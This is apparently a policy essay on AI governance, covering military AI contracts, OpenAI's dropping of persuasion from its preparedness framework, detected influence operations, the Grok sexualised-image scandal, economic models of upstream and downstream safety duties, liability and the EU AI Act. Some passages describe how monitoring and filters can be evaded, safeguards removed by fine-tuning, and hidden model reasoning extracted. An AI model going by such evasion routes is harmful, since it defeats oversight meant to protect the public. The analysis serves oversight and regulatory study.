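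The Department's conduct gives another reason to doubt OpenAI's stack. The government defended Anthropic's designation by saying the company might alter or disable Claude during an operation, which turned out to be impossible once the model was deployed. Yet OpenAI says it runs live classifiers around its models and can update them whenever it wants, so it has much more power to interrupt an operation than Anthropic had. Either the Department trusts OpenAI with that power, or it doesn't expect the classifiers to block anything it wants to do. If the second is true, the classifiers won't add much to the Department's own judgement about what is lawful.

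OpenAI's agreement doesn't fit the definition of policy laundering neatly. OpenAI says it had stayed out of classified deployment because its safeguards weren't ready, so it wasn't giving up an existing ban there. The Department's demand comes closer. The Department wanted Anthropic to remove two bans and offered the law as the remaining limit, without showing that the law prohibited the same uses. But its main argument was about who should make the decision, and its claim that the public would be equally safe was secondary.

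OpenAI's clauses are narrower than Anthropic's bans were, but OpenAI may be able to see and block some violations, whereas Anthropic couldn't detect them. A filter that works would protect the public better than a promise nobody can check, especially from surveillance. The value of such filters depends on how often they work and on whether OpenAI may use one against a lawful order.

### Google's reported terms

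Google's agreement is harder to assess because the accounts of its terms rest on unnamed sources. According to these accounts, Google would help the government adjust the company's safety filters on request and would have no veto over lawful operations. In September, Biddle was still waiting for the government to release the other companies' equivalents of OpenAI's classified contract, so the reported terms can't be treated as confirmed wording.

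If the reports are accurate, Google gave up the choice of when to change its filters, which OpenAI says it kept. The customer would ask for a change, and Google would help make it. This could be reasonable, for example if a filter kept blocking army doctors who asked about nerve agents. But a filter is weak protection against a customer who can have it changed, even if it still stops individual soldiers from misusing the model.

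Google's obligation to help may also not require it to make every change requested. It might be able to propose a narrower change, or refuse one that would affect its other customers. This is the most important detail, and it is unclear from the reports.

Google reportedly has no veto over lawful operations, and none of OpenAI's published clauses gives it one either, so their positions may differ less in practice than they appear to. OpenAI's case depends on its filters being able to act as a veto without the contract calling them one. Google's reported terms would at least make it clear that the government has the final decision.

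### Who should decide

The government argues that elected officials and the law should control the military. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or cut off funding, but neither voters nor soldiers choose the head of an AI company. Commanders also need to know that their tools will work. Michael said that Anthropic had proposed in December 2025 that the Department call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the bans, but a commander under attack can't wait for a company to answer. Thayer (2026) makes this case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

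This argument is strong, and the companies accept much of it. Amodei wrote that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions. OpenAI points out in its principles for national security work that it is neither elected nor an oversight body. A company that can block an unlawful surveillance programme could also block a lawful operation that most voters support, and the next company with that power might have worse judgement than Anthropic.

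But this argument supports buying from another supplier more than punishing one that refuses. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another company. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reports that when Lin first blocked the designation in March, she wrote that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude". A manufacturer can refuse to sell brakes for a vehicle too heavy for them without taking command of the army. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was similar, since it thought Claude was not yet reliable enough and that mistakes could be catastrophic.

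The appeal to law also depends on the law being adequate, which Anthropic disputed. It argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing statutes were not written for. An agency might lawfully buy phone location records, shopping histories and lists of people's contacts, each of which reveals fairly little about any individual. A model could combine them to infer who attended a protest, who organised it and who might attend the next one. The Federation of American Scientists described the same danger and noted that it exists even if the government obtained every dataset legally.

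Anthropic was probably right about the gap, but a contract ban is a poor way to fill it. The ban protected Americans only from surveillance with Claude, and OpenAI agreed to supply the military within a day of Anthropic's refusal. The ban also depended on one company's willingness to lose a great deal of money, which was admirable but shouldn't be relied on again.

OpenAI argues that technical controls protect people better than contract wording. This is often right for prompts that are dangerous whoever sends them, because a filter can block them immediately, without legal action. OpenAI (2026) says it also trains its models to avoid helping with mass domestic surveillance and to reinforce human oversight. But the difference between lawful intelligence and domestic surveillance usually depends on context that a model may lack, such as who the target is and what authority the agency has.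 Somebody still has to define what the filter should block, and the real authority to refuse belongs to whoever is allowed to overrule that definition.

OpenAI's position is also in tension with the government's. If OpenAI's filters can stop the Department from doing something lawful, the company has the private veto that Hegseth objected to. Otherwise, its red lines go no further than the law and the Department's reading of it. OpenAI did not have to resolve this tension in public, which may be one reason it reached an agreement.

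Legislation would settle the question of who can refuse better than any of these contracts. If Congress prohibited mass AI surveillance of Americans and required human control of certain weapons, the limits would bind every supplier, and nobody could describe them as a company's attempt to command the armed forces. OpenAI supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That position is right, though it is easy for a supplier to take because a law would also bind its competitors.

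Somebody would then have to enforce the statute inside classified systems. An inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog) or a congressional committee could do this if the law gave them records of what the military asked the models to do. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by large AI suppliers to the Pentagon. Reporting would help Congress learn what had gone wrong but would not by itself give anyone the power to stop an operation.

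## Whether misuse can be seen and stopped after release

The authority to stop a harmful use does little good if the company doesn't notice the use in time. A company's ability to detect and stop misuse is hard to judge in classified systems because little about them is public, but commercial services leave more evidence. In 2025 OpenAI stopped testing its models for persuasiveness before release and said it would handle the risk through usage rules and investigations. The following winter, xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualised pictures of real people on a huge scale, and X, the social network it runs on, warned that users who made illegal images would face consequences.

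### OpenAI's change of approach to persuasion

In the first version of its safety framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI promised to measure several dangers, including persuasion. It rated each model low, medium, high or critical on each danger. According to *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), the company had said it would not release any model that presented more than a medium risk. If a model became too good at changing people's minds, OpenAI would therefore have had to reduce the risk before releasing it.

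The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: somebody can describe how the capability would lead to severe harm.
2. Measurable: tests can closely follow the capability that matters.
3. Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. Net new: nobody could cause the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
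5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly undo it.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion does not fit these criteria. It cited its definition of severe harm but did not discuss the other four criteria. That definition suits epidemics and attacks on power grids better than politics, since a manipulated election might do great damage without killing anyone.

OpenAI listed several other ways of dealing with persuasion. Its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, rules out using them to manipulate political views. Its usage rules cover political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigators look for misuse, including covert influence operations. It also supported state bills on labelling the origin of AI content, because it thought many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. The rule on campaigning is slightly unclear, because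 OpenAI called it a prohibition in the framework's changelog but wrote only of "restricting" such use in the announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn that this was reasonable. Persuasion is hard to evaluate before release, he said, and more ambiguous than help with a biological attack. Propagandists and vaccination campaigns can both use it, and researchers have used chatbots to get people to question conspiracy theories. But Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights manipulated media, called the change a mistake given how persuasive the models were becoming. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might drop risks from their frameworks just as AI systems came close to posing them.

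The change fits the definition of policy laundering fairly well. OpenAI replaced a rule that could block a release with measures that take effect after release. Its main justification was that persuasion fell outside the new criteria. If it had given only that reason, it would have been openly removing a safeguard against a danger it had tracked for sixteen months. But it also assured readers that other controls would handle the risk.

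OpenAI also didn't show that the new controls were equivalent to the old limit. For the dangers OpenAI still tracks, its framework requires a report on how well the safeguards work. A developer relying on monitoring would have to show that it can stop malicious users before they cause an unacceptable amount of harm. Persuasion is now outside the framework, so OpenAI doesn't have to show this for the monitoring that replaced the old limit.

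### What OpenAI's investigators have found

OpenAI does find misuse. CoinGape's *OpenAI Bans Russia and Iran-Linked Accounts Over Secret Influence Operations* reports that the company has found 30 influence operations since early 2024, or about one a month. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* reports that in June 2026 it banned two groups of accounts that probably came from China, one of which had generated comments and images blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills. In *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*, Paganini (2026) reported another ban in August, on Russian accounts that used AI-written posts and a fake "sovereignty" index to push pro-Russian views.

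The most serious case came in October. In *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, OpenAI described a Russian operation that ran a fake think tank in Latin America. Local employees interviewed experts and wrote reports, apparently in good faith. According to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators also claimed to have impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Peruvian outlet reported on one such event. After a Polish news report about it, a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning entry to professed supporters of Bandera. OpenAI rated the operation's impact at the second-highest level on a scale developed by researchers, higher than any other operation it had disrupted.

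OpenAI banned a group of Iranian accounts whose operators had invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish articles and pitch them to real news outlets. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that about a dozen outlets carried nearly 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026. The first had therefore appeared about fifteen months before OpenAI's report. A ban prevents further articles, but people had already read the earlier ones.

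The Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for their superiors, and AI-generated fakes were a minority of their work. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations, told KJZZ that this shortcut helped get them caught. OpenAI was lucky, because a more careful team could have written its own reports and used ChatGPT only for its articles. The reports are also unreliable evidence of impact, because the operators sometimes asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, and OpenAI couldn't corroborate all their claims.

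None of these reports shows how much misuse OpenAI missed. Thirty operations might be most of those that used ChatGPT or a small fraction of them, and an increase in reports could mean more misuse or better detection. OpenAI also did not disclose how many accounts were involved in the October cases.

OpenAI could estimate its miss rate by hiring outsiders to run harmless mock campaigns without telling its investigators. If the investigators found 12 of 40, the public would know that OpenAI misses about 70% of campaigns like those. OpenAI already publishes success rates for attacks on its own business. According to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, it acts against thousands or tens of thousands of accounts each week for trying to copy its models. In one internal test, an attack that recovered a model's hidden reasoning worked 54% of the time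 against an older model and 0.2% of the time against a newer one. Copying may be easier to recognise than propaganda, but these figures show that OpenAI can measure a defence and enforce its rules at scale.

OpenAI has put more people on elections. *Tech giants try to stem flow of US midterm election disinformation* (Myers) describes a monitoring centre that the company opened on 29 October 2026, shortly before the US midterms. More than a dozen people worked in one room in San Francisco, and scores were involved overall. ChatGPT had about a billion users by then, five times as many as in 2024, so the staff relied on software to flag suspicious prompts. They also had less outside help, because social media companies had cut the teams that police election disinformation and the Trump administration had dismantled government teams that countered efforts to disrupt voting. Those teams could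 see where a false story was spreading, which a chatbot company usually can't.

### How persuasive the models have become

The evidence on persuasion has improved a great deal since OpenAI changed its framework. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model without being told which, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI model about something non-political, so the researchers could subtract any change that would have happened anyway.

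The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. The best of the debaters, canvassers and tournament winners could earn £1,000. The debaters also chose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of research.

| Human persuaders | Experience | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---:|
| 132 members of the public | None required | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 conversations | 5.9 |
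| 87 winners of a persuasion tournament | Top tenth of 1,154 entrants | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | At least a semi-final in a major international competition | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters then spent about eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them. On a slightly different calculation, this cut AI's lead over them from 6.0 points to 4.1. The two sides tied only when the researchers made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters did. Normally it produced almost 300 words in under a second and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when it was slowed down. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people were very bad at noticing which claims were false.

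In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, Claude increased the average gift by 21.3 pence, and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. The extra generosity had also disappeared. The participants were paid volunteers who gave a stranger several minutes of attention, which few voters would do for a political campaign.

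These results weaken the argument that persuasion is too hard to test before release. The models in the experiments were already public, but a developer could test an unreleased model the same way. The developer would have to recruit many people, though far fewer than for a study comparing several models with five groups of humans.

The fading effects give OpenAI's argument more support, since its fifth criterion requires harm that is immediate or impossible to undo. But a new opinion only has to last until election day to change a vote. The experiments didn't measure how much of the effect remained after a week.

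The persuasion looked ordinary, which is worrying for monitoring. The AI models won mainly by giving people a lot of information quickly, as a chatbot does when someone asks about housing policy. A monitor might notice one account holding thousands of similar conversations with voters, but would struggle to identify what was wrong with any one of them.

### Grok and the sexualised images

Grok should have been much easier to monitor. It replied to users publicly on X, which belongs to the same group of companies, so its owner could see both the requests and the pictures. Late in 2025, users found that they could post a photograph of a real person and ask Grok to undress that person. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* dates the surge in these images to 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. X didn't restrict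 the feature until 8 January.

Estimates by The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the total at 1.8 million or more sexualised images of women in nine days. The Center also estimated at least 23,000 images of children, a figure Vergnolle (2026) uses in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. AI Forensics, a research group, looked at 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the last week of December. According to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*, 53% showed people in "minimal attire", and 2% of those images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. A Google model judged the ages, so the 2% figure is rough. The estimates count different things over different periods, and some of the images may have been legal, but all of them indicate a very large problem.

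X maintained that it removed illegal content and suspended offending accounts. Gamereactor's *Ofcom escalates Grok probe* reports that X also warned that anyone who used Grok to make unlawful images would face consequences. The warning might deter some people, but enforcement could not keep up with production. Grok made 1.8 million images in nine days, or 200,000 a day. At thirty seconds an image, a reviewer would get through 960 in an eight-hour shift, so X would have needed more than 200 reviewers a day just to look at them. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Software could have done most of the sorting, but software that can recognise an unlawful image could also block it before anyone sees it.

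Punishing users also leaves the victim with a picture that other people may have copied. X and xAI eventually restricted what Grok would generate, an upstream control they could have adopted before the scandal. The restrictions didn't work perfectly. According to *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026), Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images when users said the people in them had not consented.

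#### What the regulators have done

Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases ask a court to block a service (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). In October, nine months later, Ofcom said it had gathered its evidence and would now decide whether X had complied. It had not yet issued even a provisional decision, and X would have the right to respond to one before any final ruling.

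Ofcom's powers also have a gap. Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026) explains that UK law treats an AI image shared on a social network like any other user's post, but doesn't cover some chatbots that interact only with their own user. Ofcom could therefore investigate pictures on X but not the making of illegal images in the separate Grok app. It still persuaded xAI, now called SpaceXAI, to restrict the app.

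The European Commission ordered X to preserve its documents on Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. In late January, the Commission opened formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026) notes that one issue is whether X should have sent the Commission a special risk assessment before adding Grok's features. Malaysia and Indonesia also took action. The Commission's case was still open in early December, when an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect.

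Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as low risk because X considered its controls adequate. This looks like decoupling, since X had the assessment procedure the law required but left out the product that caused the trouble.

#### Whether this was policy laundering

The Grok case probably doesn't meet the definition, because the public evidence doesn't show that anybody weakened an earlier safeguard. Vergnolle writes that Grok's guardrails "were removed, or never built". If xAI never built them, it released a product with a weak safeguard and left users to bear the liability, rather than weakening a safeguard it already had. X's warning about consequences came after the images had spread, so it can't have been the reason for an earlier decision unless X was already making that argument internally.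 The documents that the Commission told X to keep might settle this.

X's blue ticks are closer to the definition of policy laundering. When X was still called Twitter, it confirmed the identity of notable account holders before giving them a tick. X later sold ticks to anonymous subscribers and dealt with impersonation partly after it happened. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) reports the Commission's calculation that X's human reviewers spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds on each application, too little to verify anyone's identity. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for the ticks and two other breaches, two years after opening its investigation. The case would count as policy laundering if X had defended the change by pointing to its later checks.

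### How far a developer can see

X and xAI had an unusually clear view of what Grok was doing, but most developers see much less. Suppose a software company builds a chat tool on a developer's model and sells it to a marketing agency, which uses it to talk to voters for a client that wants to stay anonymous. The developer sees the software company's requests, mixed with those of its other customers. The software company knows the agency but may never have heard of the client. The agency knows the client but has no incentive to report what it is doing.

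In 2023 Cobbe and colleagues called this limit the "accountability horizon". An organisation in a supply chain can see little beyond the companies it deals with directly, so it may know nothing about how people use its product two steps away. A ban on political campaigning has to appear in every contract in the chain, and each company can check only its own customers.

AI supply chains are also large and poorly documented. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of more than 13,000 public documents that identified relationships among about 9,700 organisations. It warns that the map is incomplete because many deals are private. A regulator investigating one harmful conversation might need records from several organisations, possibly in different countries.

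Even a direct customer can be hard to monitor. Hospitals and law firms often want a developer to delete their prompts quickly or never store them. This protects patients and clients but also removes the history an investigator would need to connect requests that look harmless individually. Some customers run a model on their own hardware, so the developer may receive no records, and a few, such as the military users of Claude, work on classified networks.

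Developers can't monitor downloaded models, and these models also weaken the monitoring of those that developers keep on their own servers. When OpenAI bans an influence operation, the operators can continue with a model they have downloaded, and OpenAI can't tell from its own servers whether they have switched models or stopped. Users can also evade filters, and a count of blocked requests doesn't include the ones that got through.

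Anyone weighing a promise to monitor misuse should therefore ask what share of the model's use the developer can actually see.

### Where later checks beat testing

Testing before release also misses some kinds of misuse. OpenAI's old persuasion score could have shown that a model was good at changing opinions, but not that one of its users planned to invent a think tank and deceive schools in Peru. The old limit might well have failed to stop that operation, which didn't depend much on the model's persuasive power. A less persuasive model could have written the same reports to Moscow. Investigators caught the operation because they could watch what particular accounts did over time, which is the advantage that Narayanan and Kapoor claim for controls applied after release.

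But the investigators and the test cover different dangers. Investigators are good at finding deceptive groups that leave a trail, while a test can show whether a model would give an unusual advantage to anyone who used it for persuasion, including people whose accounts look normal.

Regulators also find problems that nobody was testing for. While investigating the Grok images, Ofcom discovered that X sometimes showed age-restricted pornography to accounts whose owners had not proved they were adults. X changed its service, and Ofcom dropped that part of the investigation, though it still monitors the age checks. The fault was in how X handled accounts, so no test of Grok would have revealed it.

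Ofcom has also got X to accept targets that outsiders can check. In May 2026 X promised to review UK users' reports of suspected terrorist and hate content within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours. Its first quarterly figures met both targets, and Ofcom is comparing them with its own tests. These figures are much better evidence than a list of successful investigations, because they cover every report and Ofcom is checking them. But Ofcom is still concerned about how well X takes down illegal posts after reviewing them. The figures also leave out illegal posts that nobody reported.

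## Whether anyone downstream has a reason to enforce: economic models of shared safety duties

A company that can detect and stop misuse may still prefer not to, because enforcement costs money and loses customers, and the people it protects are often strangers. Economists study this problem by modeling each company's income and spending, then working out what it would do if it cared only about profit. Most companies have other motives too, but those can change when management does, so a promised control is more dependable if enforcing it is also profitable.

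Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, applied this method to two companies that share the work of making an AI product safe. They found that a rule for the downstream company can leave the product less safe than no rule at all, even if the company obeys it completely. This result counts against replacing an upstream safeguard with a rule for downstream companies.

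### A developer and a specialist

In the model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist adapts it for one field, such as medical screening. The simplest version treats safety as a single number that starts at zero. Events happen in this order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist, both or neither.
2. The two companies bargain over how to split the revenue.
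3. The developer decides how safe to make the system, and pays for it.
4. The specialist decides how much safety to add, and pays for that.
5. They sell the product and divide the revenue as agreed.

Either company can drop out, and then both earn nothing. Revenue rises in proportion to the finished product's safety, so customers in this model pay for safety. Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds, so doubling the improvement costs four times as much.

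Suppose the developer brings safety to s₀, the specialist brings it to s₁, and the developer's share of the revenue is d. Their profits are:

- developer: d × r × s₁ − c₀ × s₀²
- specialist: (1 − d) × r × s₁ − c₁ × (s₁ − s₀)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety is for each company.

The table's illustrative numbers use the paper's formulas with r, c₀ and c₁ all equal to 1. Unlike the paper, the table fixes the split at half each, whatever the regulator does.

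| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Specialist must reach 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Developer must reach 0.50, specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

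With no rule, each company adds 0.25 and stops, because any further improvement would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to reach 0.40, which is below the 0.50 the product already reaches. The developer knows the specialist will have to deliver 0.40 however little safety the developer contributes. It can therefore contribute none, collect half the revenue and make 0.200, slightly more than before. The specialist does all the safety work and keeps only 0.040, which is still better than dropping out. As a result, final safety falls from 0.50 to 0.40.

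Before the rule, the developer couldn't have relied on a specialist to make up for missing safety work, because a specialist that received a system with none would have added only 0.25. The rule guarantees that someone else will make up most of the difference.

In this illustration, a minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, one between 0.375 and 0.50 makes the product less safe, and one above 0.50 makes it safer. But even at 0.60 the developer adds only 0.05, just enough to keep the specialist from giving up. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum lowers safety in every game of this simple type where both companies get a share of the revenue. The loss can be tiny, as in their own worked example, where a minimum of 0.49 lowers safety from 0.50 to 0.49. It tends to be larger when the developer takes more of the revenue.

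All this assumes penalties so strict that the specialist always complies, which is optimistic for a control that is only promised. Suppose the developer adds nothing because it expects the specialist to reach 0.40, but the regulator never checks. The specialist would then add 0.25 and earn 0.063 instead of 0.040, and the product would be half as safe as it was before anyone announced a rule.

### Minimums for both companies

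The last row of the table uses a pair of minimums from the paper. Under these minimums, both companies make more money than they would with no rule, yet they need a regulator to make them comply.

Suppose the developer and the specialist agree privately that the developer will reach 0.50 and the specialist will then reach 1.00. Once the developer has paid for its part, the specialist can raise its profit from 0.250 to 0.313 by adding only 0.25. That leaves the developer with 0.125, less than it would have had without the deal. The developer expects this, so it doesn't make the deal. A rule that binds both companies prevents the specialist from cutting back, which is why Laufer and colleagues call regulation a commitment device. A private contract might do the same if a court could measure safety well enough to enforce it, but safety is hard to measure that well for most AI products.

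The benefit doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Laufer and colleagues show that raising the safety minimums slightly above what the companies would do anyway can leave both better off, provided the finished product's minimum rises by twice as much as the developer's. As they suggest, this may be why some companies ask for regulation. But a developer that wants rules only for its customers may be seeking the result in the second row of the table, where it makes a little more money and the public gets a less safe product.

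Laufer and colleagues also studied a version in which the companies invest in both performance and safety. They solved 49,686 games with different minimums and revenue splits, and weak rules on the specialist still backfired. The rules that benefited both companies put roughly equal burdens on them. In some other games, where work on one quality affected the cost of the other, regulating only the specialist led the developer to put all its effort into performance and leave safety to the specialist.

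### How far to trust the result

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, built a similar model and found no backfiring. In it, one provider sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The provider suffers no direct loss, but it can charge more for a safer AI model because the agencies will have fewer accidents.

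In this model, when a regulator sets a minimum safety level for the agencies, the provider never reduces its investment in safety and may increase it. The agencies would otherwise have to pay for the extra safety themselves, so they are willing to pay the provider to do some of it.

Tsoy attributes the different result to Laufer and colleagues' model, which has simpler costs and no competition or detailed bargaining. The order of events probably matters too. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies split the revenue before the developer invests, so a developer that invests less keeps the same share. In Tsoy's, the provider invests first and then negotiates, so a less safe AI model earns a lower fee. Tsoy's version is closer to the case of a customer that tests a finished AI model before agreeing on a price, while Laufer and colleagues' is closer to that of a customer with a long contract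 covering future AI models.

Tsoy's results offer some support for relying on downstream companies. Competition generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. But the provider may invest too little, because it pays the whole cost of an improvement and receives only part of the benefit. The downstream companies would collectively be willing to pay the provider to invest more, but they don't achieve this by negotiating separately.

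Neither model uses data on what AI companies do, and both leave out important dangers. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and assumes perfect enforcement, and the main welfare measure doesn't directly count the harm accidents do to consumers. Laufer and colleagues assume that a specialist can only add to the safety it receives, but real companies can also remove safeguards.

A weak downstream rule may therefore do no harm in practice. But an official who proposes one cannot assume that developers will carry on as before. If a developer's safeguard is voluntary, the new rule may lead the developer to spend less on it.

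### When courts are the later control

Some people who oppose rules before release would rather let victims sue afterwards. Liability can make a company careful, but only if the company expects to pay when something goes wrong. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) identified four things that decide whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for all the harm, how likely the injurer is to escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

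A criminal gang could rent an AI telephone agent from a small company, have it pose as a bank's fraud department, and steal from thousands of pensioners.

The company knows far more than a regulator about its customers and what an unusual pattern of calls looks like. This favours liability, which lets the company choose its precautions. A regulator would have to write a rule for many kinds of telephone agent, and might ban something useful or miss the gang's method. But the company may know little about the underlying model, including how easily someone can get it to impersonate a bank. The model's developer is better placed to find that out.

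A serious problem for liability is that the company may be unable to pay. A firm with a few employees and rented computers can cause losses many times greater than its assets, and once it is bankrupt, a larger judgment makes no difference to it. The developer could probably pay, but a court might instead blame the company that failed to check its customer.

The company may also avoid being sued. A pensioner who has lost $800 remembers a voice on the phone but doesn't know which company's software produced it. Even a victim who finds out may decide that the loss is too small to justify a lawsuit.

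Liability is generally cheaper to administer than regulation, because courts spend money only when somebody brings a case, while a regulator has to supervise careful companies as well as careless ones. The difference narrows if thousands of small claims each need expert evidence about how the software works.

The company's limited money and the victims' limited chance of suing successfully weaken its incentive to prevent harm more together than separately. Suppose that, without customer checks, the gang will cause $1 million of losses in a year. Checks would prevent this and cost $100,000. The company has $300,000, and there is a 20% chance that victims will sue successfully. It expects to pay 20% of $300,000, or $60,000, so it skips the checks. Removing either limit would make the checks worth buying, because the company would expect to pay $200,000 if it had enough money to pay in full,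 or $300,000 if a successful lawsuit were certain.

*A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell 1984) finds that neither liability nor regulation is always better and that it is generally best to use both. Regulators make mistakes because they lack information, while liability deters too little when injurers can't pay or victims don't sue. An earlier version of the comparison, Shavell (1983), concludes that activities with serious hazards to health or the environment generally need direct limits. AI help with a pathogen belongs in that group, since no company could compensate the victims of an epidemic.

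"The courts will deal with it" is a poor reason to repeal a rule unless supporters of repeal can show that victims will be able to identify the company responsible and that the company will be able to pay damages. Compulsory records of who used a system would help victims identify the company, but the records would have to exist before the harm.

### How the EU divides the work

The EU's AI Act assigns duties at several points in the supply chain. A company that provides a general-purpose model must document it for certain users, including companies that build on it. If the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider must also evaluate it and protect it against cyberattack. A system provider sells an AI application, often based on another company's model. Its main duties, which include managing risks and making the system accurate and robust, apply if the application is high-risk,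 for example because a school or court will use it for important decisions. A deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority.

Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues (2026), in *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems*, read the Act as making deployers accountable for providing human oversight, keeping logs and telling people they are dealing with AI. They point out that a deployer usually can't see the earlier decisions its own duties depend on. A hospital can assign a doctor to supervise a system, for instance, but the doctor may not know which patients were missing from the training data.

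They also sorted 33 provisions from the Act and two other governance frameworks by the stage of development they apply to. Ten of the 11 provisions on data and training affect how people build the system. The 22 provisions for later stages all require evidence, such as documentation and incident reports. The sorting depends on their interpretation, but it fits the concern that a company can have excellent paperwork for a system whose basic design nobody outside the company has checked.

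The Act at least places duties both upstream and downstream, as Laufer and colleagues recommend. The code of practice for the most capable models is a good example of an upstream minimum. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, companies that follow it must always assess four dangers, including harmful manipulation. This overlaps with the persuasion risk OpenAI removed from its own framework. The code is voluntary, but a company that ignores it must still comply with the Act another way.

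The division of work is less convincing when a company adapts somebody else's system. A company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the original provider's duties. The original provider must then help, and a recent amendment specifies that this includes supplying technical documents, describing known failures and giving access for testing. But Gardhouse and colleagues note that the original provider owes none of this if it has "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use.

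This exception is reasonable for a provider that really wants to keep its product out of hospitals and courts. But any provider can use it to avoid the work. It can add the sentence to its terms, keep selling to companies that it suspects will ignore it, and leave them to meet the high-risk duties without its help. The European Commission has been stricter about a related tactic. Under its draft guidelines of May 2026, a disclaimer will not keep a general-purpose system out of the high-risk category if the provider's other materials show that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable. Regulators should treat the exception the same way, although the high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

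### Companies that modify models

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) focuses on companies and individuals who change another developer's model by training it further on their own data (fine-tuning), connecting it to new tools, or building software around it.

People who modify a model can make it more dangerous without meaning to. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened a model's safeguards. In other studies, researchers deliberately removed the safeguards at low cost. Modifications can also make a model more capable. In one set of tests, most of the techniques improved performance more than using five times as much training computation would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

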